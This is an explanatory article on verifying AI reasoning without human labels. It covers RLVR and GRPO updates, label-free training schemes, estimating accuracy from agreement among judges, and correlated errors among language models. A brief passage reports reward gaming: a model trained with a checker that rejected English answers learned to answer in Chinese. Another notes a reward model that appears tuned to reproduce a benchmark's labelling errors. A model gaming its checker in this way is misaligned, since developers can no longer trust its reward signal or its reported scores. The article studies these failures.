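# Can AI reasoning be verified without human labels?

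## What counts as a human-labelled signal?

Verifying AI reasoning means determining whether an AI system's answers, and the steps that lead to them, are correct. For language models, people have done much of this work. They write worked solutions, mark outputs right or wrong, and pick the better of two replies, and training then pushes the model towards what they approved. Many recent proposals use software to do the marking instead. Models vote on an answer, check their own steps, grade one another, or search for proofs that a program can check. Some of these proposals are presented as needing no human involvement, but whether that is true depends on what counts as involvement.

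*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems for training and testing language models. In one problem, James hires a carriage from five o'clock until nine. One hour is free, the first paid hour costs 15 dollars, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". The task is to work out how much he pays. A language model might answer in four steps: the hire lasts four hours; three of them are paid; they cost 15, 30 and 60 dollars; the total is 105 dollars. The answer stored in GSM8K is 75 dollars, so a program that compares the two numbers marks the model wrong.

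The model's arithmetic is correct. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the phrase can mean twice the previous hour or twice the first hour, and the second reading gives 15 + 30 + 30 = 75. They think repeated doubling is the more natural English, and 107 of 134 models chose it. Calculation can't settle which total is right, because someone has to decide what the question meant, and the stored answer reflects the decision of the person who wrote it.

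### The basic terms

A verifier is any procedure, program or model that scores whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. In this example, the verifier is a few lines of code. The 75 dollars is a reference answer, which is a known answer stored with the problem so that a program can grade attempts automatically. A label is a recorded judgement, attached to one item, of what is correct or preferred, such as a teacher's tick beside the model's third step.

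Ground truth is the actual correctness of an answer, whether or not anyone has recorded it, and the record can be wrong. In another GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for thirty days, which makes 240 apples. The stored answer is 150 because the worked solution in effect gives one neighbour a single apple a day. The carriage problem has a different fault: its specification, the statement of what counts as correct for a whole class of items, is ambiguous. A specification can be a theorem statement, a test suite or the rules of a game. For the carriage problem it is the wording of the question, so every attempt at the question is affected by the ambiguity.

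Such faults are uncommon in GSM8K but not negligible. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem went into the collection if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent had serious errors. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a sample of 1,000, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate at 5 percent. Both audits looked for errors where a model disagreed with the stored answer, so they would miss a question where the models' answers and the answer key reflect the same misreading. Vendrow and colleagues call their count a lower bound for that reason.

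The remaining terms concern training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training is whatever developers do next to shape its behaviour, often with human demonstrations or preferences. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and that model's scores serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, counts rewards from running code and from formal validation under the same name. For the common case with stored answers, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the quantity to maximise as

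$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^\star)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,\big[\,r(y, y^\star)\,\big]$$

where D is a set of problems x with reference answers y*, the model π with parameters θ produces an answer y, and r is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The human contribution sits inside D. Suppose the model attempts the carriage problem eight times, and six attempts end at 105 and two at 75. The average reward is 0.25. A standard update weights each attempt by its reward minus that average, so each 75 gets +0.75 and each 105 gets −0.25. Nobody looked at any of the eight attempts, yet training moves the model towards the reading that one problem writer had in mind.

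This kind of RLVR is outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer, whereas process supervision gives feedback on each step. The difference matters because, as Cobbe and colleagues noted, flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. For example, a solution that miscounts the hire as five paid hours at 15 dollars also ends at 75 and earns full reward. Catching the error requires judging the steps, and Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used human annotators to do this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

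### Why replace human feedback?

These proposals replace a person's judgement of an output with a signal from an AI system's own reasoning or outputs. G-Zero, a training method from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), is a recent example. One model writes a question and a hint. Another answers the question with and without the hint, and is trained to prefer the hinted answer. The less probable the hint makes the unhinted answer, the more reward the hint-writer gets. Training uses no person, stored answer or separate judge to decide which answer is better.

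One motive for doing without human labels is cost. Uesato and colleagues ran their comparison only on GSM8K because recruiting annotators with the expertise to assess written reasoning had a large up-front cost, even for school arithmetic. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that the cost rises as reasoning gets longer and tasks take more steps.

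The other motive is to train models that do better than people. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue that such models will have to train on problems whose solutions people do not know and so cannot grade. This argument is weaker than it looks, because checking a solution can be far easier than finding it. Someone who could never have factored a large number can still check the factors by multiplying them. Shafayat and colleagues build on the same asymmetry, which they call a generation-verification gap. The argument is strongest where checking is no easier than solving, or where the work is too long for anyone to read.

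### Six places where human judgement enters

A method can drop human judgement at one point and keep it at another. There are six points to check.

1. Labels on single items. A person marks this solution, this step or this pair of replies. When a paper calls its method label-free, this is usually what it has removed.

2. Reference answers and tests. A person fixes the standard in advance and a program applies it to every attempt. Tests can be wrong too: Land and Bikel found faulty programs that a widely used benchmark listed as the better answer because its tests never exercised the fault.

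3. The specification, including the wording of the task. Besides the carriage problem, Land and Bikel give a programming task that asks for "None" when a list has no second-smallest element, while the function it prescribes can return only an integer. No program can satisfy both instructions.

4. The text and feedback that formed the model used as verifier. A model that grades answers, whether its own or another model's, brings standards from its training, which began with text that people wrote and often continued with their preferences. If most models take "twice the cost" to mean repeated doubling, the likeliest reason is that most writers of English do.

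5. The choice of settings and of when to stop training. In G-Zero, Huang and colleagues penalise hints longer than 200 characters, penalise near-duplicate questions and throw away the half of the answer pairs on which the hint had the largest effect. Shafayat and colleagues train on majority votes with no labels, but because accuracy can later collapse they suggest a small labelled set for deciding when to stop.

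6. The final evaluation. Evidence that a label-free method works usually comes from a benchmark with human-written answers. Huang and colleagues, for instance, report a gain of 5.21 points on AIME 25, a mathematics competition.

Errors in the final evaluation are easy to overlook because a benchmark score looks like a fact about the model. Land and Bikel found one reward model that agreed with the answer key on 78 percent of the items they had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Either it had been trained on the benchmark's data or its developers had tuned it too closely to that benchmark, and we can't tell which from the responses alone. Either way, part of its high score came from reproducing labelling errors.

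### The ladder from L0 to L4

Yang and colleagues sort methods by how much of the learning process still needs people to keep supplying something. Their ladder has five levels.

| Level | Source of feedback and tasks during learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, per-instance human supervision | Each training item comes with a human answer, preference or judgement | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model: a program compares its mathematics answers with stored ones |
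| L1, human-grounded evaluation | A reusable evaluator applies human criteria to many outputs | DeepSeekMath V2: a trained verifier grades written proofs for correctness, completeness and rigour |
| L2, reward beyond human evaluation | Reward comes from model confidence, agreement, available references or observable outcomes; tasks still come from outside | TTRL: the most common answer among a model's own samples stands in for the answer key |
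| L3, experience beyond human design | Software also generates or selects the tasks and settings; people set broad goals and limits | EvoEnv: a pipeline writes new Python training environments and keeps those that pass its checks |
| L4, autonomous co-evolution | Feedback, tasks and model adapt together; people supply intent, safety limits and oversight | None in full; Agent-World, which diagnoses an agent's weaknesses and creates tasks to match, goes part of the way |

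DeepSeek-R1 is placed at the bottom level even though no person scores its answers, because every new problem needs a new stored answer, so automatic scoring still depends on a supply of human judgements. RLHF spans two levels, since the human comparisons belong to L0 and the reward model fitted to them belongs to L1. On the carriage problem, moving from L0 to L2 would reverse what the model is trained to do, because six of the eight attempts give 105 and a majority vote would reward that answer.

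The paper cautions that the ladder describes who is responsible for feedback and tasks during learning, and does not imply that the objectives, data, tools or environments came from anywhere but people. It applies the same caution to "human-free reward", a shorthand used in one of its diagrams. The paper concludes that scaling beyond human supervision relocates human intent but does not remove it.

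Of the six places, the ladder mostly tracks labels, reference answers and the supply of tasks. By design, it leaves out the human knowledge inside a pretrained model, so two methods on the same rung can rely on very different amounts of it. The boundaries between rungs are also not always clear. VeriFree, a method that rewards reasoning for making a stored reference answer more probable, counts as L2, although somebody may have written that answer specifically for that question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge such boundary cases and classify each method by the part of the process that has become less dependent on people, so a rung is a poor summary of a whole system.

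### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers on self-training tend to conflate three claims: that training used no human labels, that no human judgement was involved at any stage, and that the resulting system is correct.

Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero method is a good test case. A model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program and records the output. The same model must then work out one of the three (program, input or output) from the other two, and Python checks the result. To keep the tasks useful, the method gives the proposer no reward when the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise gives it more reward for harder tasks. No human writes the questions or answers in this loop, so the claim that it needs no human labels holds.

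The paper's further claim that the paradigm works "entirely without human intervention" is wrong. Its authors chose Python as the verifier, designed the three task types and set the penalties for wrong and badly formatted answers. They also started from pretrained models, and the choice of model mattered a good deal. On mathematics, a version specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the general version and finished 0.7 points ahead after training. Higher average benchmark scores do not establish that the reasoning is correct. One model trained this way, based on Llama 3.1, occasionally produced reasoning that the authors found concerning, which a reward that checks only answers and their format would not detect.

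Other titles and slogans also need explaining. *V-Zero* (2026) presents a "truly zero-human-involvement" scheme for models that handle images, but the human work it removes is preparing training data. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses no training data, but its experiments took their rewards from preference models, and the paper acknowledges that the quality of those models' judgement limits how good the trained system can get.

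Correctness is the hardest of the three to show, and it is largely independent of the other two. A system could in principle be right every time without training on any human labels, and training on millions of them doesn't guarantee reliability. A mathematical guarantee does not automatically establish correctness either. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of G-Zero comes close to the best achievable performance, but their bound includes a term for how often the hinted answer is not the better one. The guarantee is useful only if that term is small, and nothing in the training loop measures it. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing any self-taught improvement rigorously, including against models trained on human-labelled data. That brings human labels back at the final evaluation, unless a system's accuracy can be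 worked out from its unlabelled answers.

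## Can unlabelled answers alone reveal how often a system is right?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, each with 100 percent confidence, and nobody has an answer key. Without some further assumption, nobody can work out from the answers alone how many are right.

### Two worlds with the same record

The argument involves two possible worlds in which the questions, the model's answers and its stated confidences are identical. Every answer is true in world A and false in world B.

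A label-free method can use only this record and whatever anyone can compute from the model itself, such as repeated samples or the model's review of its own work. These are also identical in the two worlds, so the method must return the same estimate in both. An estimate of 100 percent accuracy is exactly right in A and off by 100 points in B. An estimate of 50 percent is off by 50 points in each, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. Collecting a million answers instead of 1,000 doesn't help, because the two worlds would match on those as well.

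World B looks absurd for questions like "Is seven a prime number?" only because readers know about primes, and that knowledge isn't in the record. The argument also applies to milder cases, which are harder to dismiss. If the worlds differ only in whether 100 of the 1,000 answers are correct, a label-free method still can't distinguish 100 percent accuracy from 90 percent.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, turns this into a theorem about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Write η(p) for the probability that an answer is right when the model states confidence p. The calibration gap is Δ(p) = η(p) − p, so a model that states 80 percent and is right 70 percent of the time has a gap of −0.1 at that point. The expected calibration error, ECE, is the average size of the gap over the model's answers. According to Wang's Theorem 7, any label-free estimate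 V of this error satisfies

$$\sup_{\Delta\in\mathcal{F}(L)} \mathbb{E}\big[\,|V-\mathrm{ECE}(\Delta)|\,\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\min(L,1)}{2}$$

Here F(L) is the set of gap functions in which the gap at two confidence levels differs by at most L times the distance between the levels. E is the average over the questions drawn, and sup takes the worst case for V over the gap functions in F(L). ECE lies between 0 and 1, so the bound for L ≥ 1 means that any label-free estimate can be off by half the scale.

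The proof uses the two-worlds argument. At every confidence level, the gap is zero in one world and min(L, 1) in the other. Both worlds produce the same observations, so V is the same in both, and in at least one of them V is off by at least min(L, 1)/2.

This proof has a small flaw, because a gap of 1 on top of 80 percent confidence would require the model to be right 180 percent of the time. The bound of one half still holds for the fully confident model described above, whose gap is 0 in world A and −1 in world B. For a model that always states 80 percent, the true calibration error lies between 0 and 0.8, so the same reasoning gives a bound of 0.4. The bound therefore depends on the model, but more unlabelled answers don't lower it in either case.

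Wang sums up the theorem as showing that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration, which is too strong. A worst-case bound rules out a method that is safe in every possible world. It leaves open how well a method does in the world we live in, where many of those possibilities are far-fetched. The theorem also concerns calibration error, and a model with poor calibration can still be more confident when it is right. A model might be right on 70 percent of the answers to which it gives 90 percent confidence, and on 40 percent of those to which it gives 60. Its numbers are misleading but their order is useful. Wang's own data show this pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions: for all three models tested, accuracy rose with confidence, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. (Wang needed the answer key to find that out.)

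Wang extends the bound to a second model that acts as the judge, however capable it is. A judge that is good at arithmetic will give good estimates of accuracy on arithmetic, but the bound still applies because it also covers the possibility that the judge is bad at arithmetic. Ruling out that possibility takes evidence about the judge beyond the unlabelled answers.

A modest number of labels is enough to measure ordinary error rates. If a system errs on 10 percent of questions and someone marks 400 randomly chosen answers, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true accuracy. Rare errors require more labels. Wang shows that detecting a calibration gap as large as the error rate ε takes on the order of 1/ε labelled answers, or about 10,000 for a system that errs once in 10,000 answers.

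### Three judges who err independently

Steinhardt and Liang (2016) noted in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* that estimating error from unlabelled data is "impossible without some assumptions". Researchers have most often assumed that several judges make independent errors.

Suppose that A, B and C answer the same yes/no questions. They could be doctors, simple classifiers or language models. Half of the true answers are yes, each judge errs equally often on both kinds of question, and a mistake by one judge is no clue to whether another has made one too. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are α₁ and α₂, their rate of agreement is therefore

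$$a_{12} = \alpha_1\alpha_2 + (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$$

The formula gets simpler if we measure each judge by b = 2α − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin-flipper and −1 for a judge who is always wrong. Then

$$2a_{12}-1 = b_1 b_2$$

The left side needs no labels, because anyone can count how often two judges agree. Say that A and B agree on 74 percent of questions, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only A:

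$$b_A^2 = \frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So b for judge A is 0.8, and dividing the other products by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, calculated without anyone marking an answer.

But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. If that is b for judge A, then b is −0.6 for B and −0.4 for C, and their accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These fit the agreement rates just as well. The two solutions correspond to the two worlds described earlier, because reversing the truth of every question turns good judges into bad ones without changing their answers.

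One outside fact is enough to choose between the solutions. For example, people may know that judges of this kind usually do better than chance. A few labels can also help. If someone marks three questions and A is right on all three, the odds shift towards the better solution by a factor of 729. On an unbalanced task, people who know that 70 percent of the true answers are yes can reject the reversed solution, which implies 30 percent.

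Shared errors are a worse problem because they cannot be detected from the data. Three judges that make identical mistakes agree on every question. All three agreement rates and all three products are then 1, so the formula returns an accuracy of 100 percent even if the judges are right only 60 percent of the time.

The estimate can go wrong even if the judges share only some of their errors. Suppose that one question in ten fools all three judges, and that on the rest each judge is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's true accuracy is 81 percent. Any two of them agree on 83.8 percent of the questions, and from this the formula gives an accuracy of about 91 percent, because it in effect counts the shared errors as correct answers.

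With three judges, the agreement rates can't test the assumption that errors are independent, because all three rates are needed to solve for the three accuracies. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, count the equations and unknowns for N judges whose errors may be related in any way. There are 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, one for each judge and each group of judges that might err together, but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates, each giving one equation. That leaves N fewer equations than unknowns, however many judges are added.

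### From patient records to classifiers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make errors in recording facts about patients when the true responses are unavailable. The algorithm starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and scores every observer against those answers. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the observers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

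Their model also handles questions with more than two answers. It describes each observer with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each response for each true answer. With five possible responses, that makes 20 unknown numbers per observer. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) solves for many judges at once using the same structure as the three-judge example, in which each pair's shared signal is a product of one number per judge.

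Platanios and colleagues tested the independence assumption on NELL, a Carnegie Mellon system that learned to sort noun phrases from the web into categories such as "river" and "beverage". Each category had several classifiers that used different evidence, such as the spelling of the phrase or the verbs that occur with it. Using three classifiers and assuming independence, they estimated error rates that differed from the true ones by an average of 2.82 percentage points. Some estimates were below 0 or above 50 percent, which the setup ruled out.

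Their alternative drops strict independence. Infinitely many solutions then fit the agreement rates, and the method picks the one in which errors are closest to independent. With four classifiers, this cut the deviation to 0.49 points. The original assumption was far off, even though NELL's developers had worked hard to make the classifiers err independently. The rate at which two of them erred together differed from the independent prediction by about eight times that prediction, on average. Choosing the least dependent solution worked well on this data, but the agreement rates don't establish that this solution is the correct one, and the researchers could check it only because they had around 20,000 labelled examples per category.

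A later paper with the same main title, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), adds logical rules. For example, a phrase can't name both a city and an animal, so if one classifier answers "city" and another "animal", at least one of them is wrong. Such rules can sometimes distinguish a solution from its reverse, because reversing every answer would violate them. On two NELL datasets with rules of this kind, the method's error estimates deviated from the truth by at least a third less than those of the best rival. People supplied the extra information by telling the system which categories exclude each other, so it is part of the specification, in the terms of the previous section.

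With more than two classes, there are more ways to reassign the names of the true classes. Steinhardt and Liang illustrate the problem of relabelling with a program trained to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart. If the two digits swapped meanings after training, no number of unlabelled images would reveal the change. Their method therefore recovers the error rates only up to a reshuffling of the class names, and reports the lowest error that any reshuffling allows. To learn a new classifier this way, they also need a "seed model" that already matches classes to names better than any reshuffling would. A small labelled set can supply this model.

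Their method considerably weakens other assumptions. It doesn't need the test data to resemble the training data, and it works for graded measures of error as well as for simple right and wrong. But it needs three parts of the input that are independent once the true class is fixed. Real images don't have this property, so Steinhardt and Liang built images that do by randomly choosing three pictures of the same digit and taking every third pixel from each. The error estimates were accurate on these images, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real data meet the condition. They call this condition the most restrictive part of their framework, and end by asking whether estimation is still possible when the three parts are somewhat dependent.

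### Language models as the judges

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, where the methods have worked better for ranking models than for estimating how often each is right.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, gave nine small language models 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. They fitted a simplified Dawid–Skene model, with one reliability number per language model, to the unlabelled answers, and weighted each language model's vote based on the odds that it is right. (In the three-judge example, the weights are proportional to log 9 for A, log 4 for B and log 2.33 for C, so B and C narrowly outvote A.) A plain majority vote scored 63.0 percent and the best single model 75.0. The weighted combination, which also used eight sampled answers per model, scored 76.9. Using weights from labelled questions instead gave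 76.2, a difference that is not statistically significant once the uncertainty of refitting is included.

Agreement alone showed which models to trust about as well as labels did, but it was a poor guide to how often the chosen answers were right. The fitted model's confidence in those answers averaged 99.1 percent, while 76.9 percent of them were right. This is probably partly because the nine models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. The method also counts each model's eight samples as separate evidence, which would raise confidence further.

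Rozza and colleagues also prove that the flip can disappear when questions have three or more options. Suppose that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Two judges who are both right always agree, but two who are both wrong will often disagree, which makes right answers distinguishable from wrong ones. Under this condition, and if the judges are independent, there is no need to assume that they beat chance. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so the ambiguity returns. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a Dawid–Skene model to yes/no verdicts from language models and resolves the ambiguity by choosing the orientation that agrees with the majority. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the majority is usually right.

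Agreement between models can be informative even without these methods. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) has three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were more accurate in the settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The paper recommends using agreement as an early indication of whether the task is feasible for a new population. That limited use seems about right, because eight settings are few and even a close correlation across them doesn't tell a researcher what accuracy to expect in a new one.

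Some shared errors can also be detected without assuming independence. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask two models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, even if we don't know which it is. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for shared error.

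Contradictions guarantee that some verdicts are wrong, but consistent models can also be wrong. If both models accept that 61 is greater than 72 and reject that it is less, their verdicts are as consistent as those of two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues use the relabelling from the two-worlds argument to prove that unlabelled verdicts can't reveal how often this happens. On three datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that between 8 and 37 percent of what two models jointly accepted was false, depending on the dataset. The contradictions certified between 2 and 11 percent. The method also needs someone to check that exactly one claim in each pair is true, because otherwise the guarantee fails.

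### How independent are language models?

The accuracy estimates require models' errors to be independent, or a precise account of how they are related, and evidence suggests that language models' errors are not independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, both models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. This also undermines the assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly, which the result about three or more options needs.

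Larger panels have the same trouble. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the formula is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

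Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Two judges can both accept a false claim by coincidence as well as because their errors are related, and Gorbett and colleagues separate the two effects. If the judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

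If two judges each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8 percent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2 percent. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they read verdicts from the models' internal activations. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another way of reading the activations, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them.

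Overlapping training text is a natural explanation for shared errors. If many writers share a misconception, models from rival companies will learn it from much the same pages. The evidence for this is indirect. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models that come from the same company, have the same architecture or are similar in size, which could reflect shared text or shared methods. They also found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more, even after allowing for company and, where known, architecture. If that trend continues, independence will become a worse assumption as models improve.

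A more realistic model of the judges can relax independence, but only by making another assumption. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that judges' scores and disagreements can't identify an error common to all the judges without an outside reference point or further assumptions. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) adds reference measurements and assumes that a single factor accounts for everything the judges' errors have in common, an assumption it calls "load-bearing and untestable". On the film-review data in Gorbett and colleagues' study, the standard Dawid–Skene estimate was below the measured rate of shared error for most pairs of models.

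All of these measurements of overlap rely on an answer key to identify errors, so mistakes in the key distort the count of shared errors. Most of the models that Land and Bikel examined gave the same answer to the carriage problem, which the key counts as a shared error but which is correct on the more natural reading of the question. Some of the extra overlap among the most accurate models may also come from correct answers that the key marks wrong.

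## Which human inputs remain when answers are checked automatically?

An answer key provides outside information about which answers are correct, and unlabelled answers lack this information. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) commonly trains on such a key, and in that form most of the human influence comes before training starts.

### One update, step by step

The eight attempts at the carriage problem can serve as the example again.

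1. The model writes several solutions, here six that end at 105 dollars and two that end at 75.
2. A program called a parser finds the final result in each solution. The prompt usually tells the model to put the result in a box or between tags, so that the parser can find it.
3. A checker compares each result with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each solution did than the others. This number is called the advantage.
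5. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, computes the advantage of solution i in a group of G solutions as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and std is the standard deviation. The top line gives the +0.75 and −0.25 calculated earlier. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, turns these into an advantage of 1.73 for each 75 and −0.58 for each 105. The same number applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution, so the sound first steps of a 105 solution lose probability along with its ending. If all eight solutions earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the question teaches the model nothing.

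GRPO also limits how far one round of training can move the model. Write ρ for a solution's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

minus a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If ε is 0.2, a solution that has already become 20 percent more likely gets no further push upwards, although it can still be pushed down. This looks like a technical detail, but it may explain why some models improve when their rewards are random.

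### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successors

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO directly to a base model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 solutions per question. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches.

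Guo and colleagues say that this kind of training removes the need for "human-labeled reasoning trajectories". That is correct, since nobody showed the model a worked solution during post-training, but it is a much narrower claim than saying the training used no human labels.

The next model, DeepSeek-R1, used human input again, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, another model imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results. A separate reward model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response marked safe or unsafe.

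Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. Some later versions change how the update is calculated. For example, Dr. GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every solution earned the same reward. Both still need an answer key. Developers have also applied RLVR to medicine and open-ended writing, where a written rubric or a model judge often has to replace the key.

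### What people still supply

Guo and colleagues list 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, in the training data for R1-Zero's successor. Each has a reference answer, which is a label that someone recorded once and a program reuses. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, so the need for a stored answer also affected what the model practised. Programs generated some of the 15,000 logic questions, and for those, people mostly contributed the rules of the puzzle.

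Stored answers contain mistakes, as the GSM8K audits showed, and other collections can be much worse. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62 percent of a sample of questions about writing database queries. They also review a study by Zhu and colleagues, who tried to build a set of wrong labels from a model's supposedly incorrect answers and found that 16.4 percent of them were right.

For programming questions, tests take the place of a known answer. Some of DeepSeek's tests came with bug reports from real software projects. For other problems, the original tests were not public, so a model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, and kept tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. This filtering relied on knowing which submissions were correct. It seems worthwhile, because in one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe,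 61.9 percent of the tests that models wrote for repair tasks were defective and rejected the known good repair.

Someone also has to decide which answers the parser and checker should treat as the same. A program that compares strings will reject 0.5 if the reference answer is 1/2. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, and the most lenient accepted 95.2 percent. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Most errors, however, are rejections of correct answers. In a separate sample of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct.

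Models adapt to these quirks. In a study also covered by the review, Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

The largest human input is probably the base model, which in DeepSeek's case was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. They also noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models, and from the human feedback used to train them, without anyone intending it.

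### Doing without a verifier

Comparing answers is hard in fields such as law or chemistry, where two correct answers may share few words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the comparison with VeriFree, the method that Yang and colleagues count as L2. The model writes its reasoning z for question x but no final answer. The training program attaches the reference answer y* and computes how probable the model finds it:

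$$R = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the model's reasoning on the carriage problem uses a price of 30 dollars for each of the last two hours. The model might give "75" a probability of 0.9, so the reward is 0.9. If the reasoning doubles the price again, the probability and the reward might both be 0.02. If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward from sampling an answer and checking for an exact match, because an answer with probability 0.9 would match nine times in ten. The probability-based reward is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer the model samples.

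VeriFree works about as well as the method it replaces, which uses a specialised model as the verifier during training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, VeriFree raised a small Qwen3 model's score from 33.3 to 46.9 percent, while training with the verifier reached 47.0 percent.

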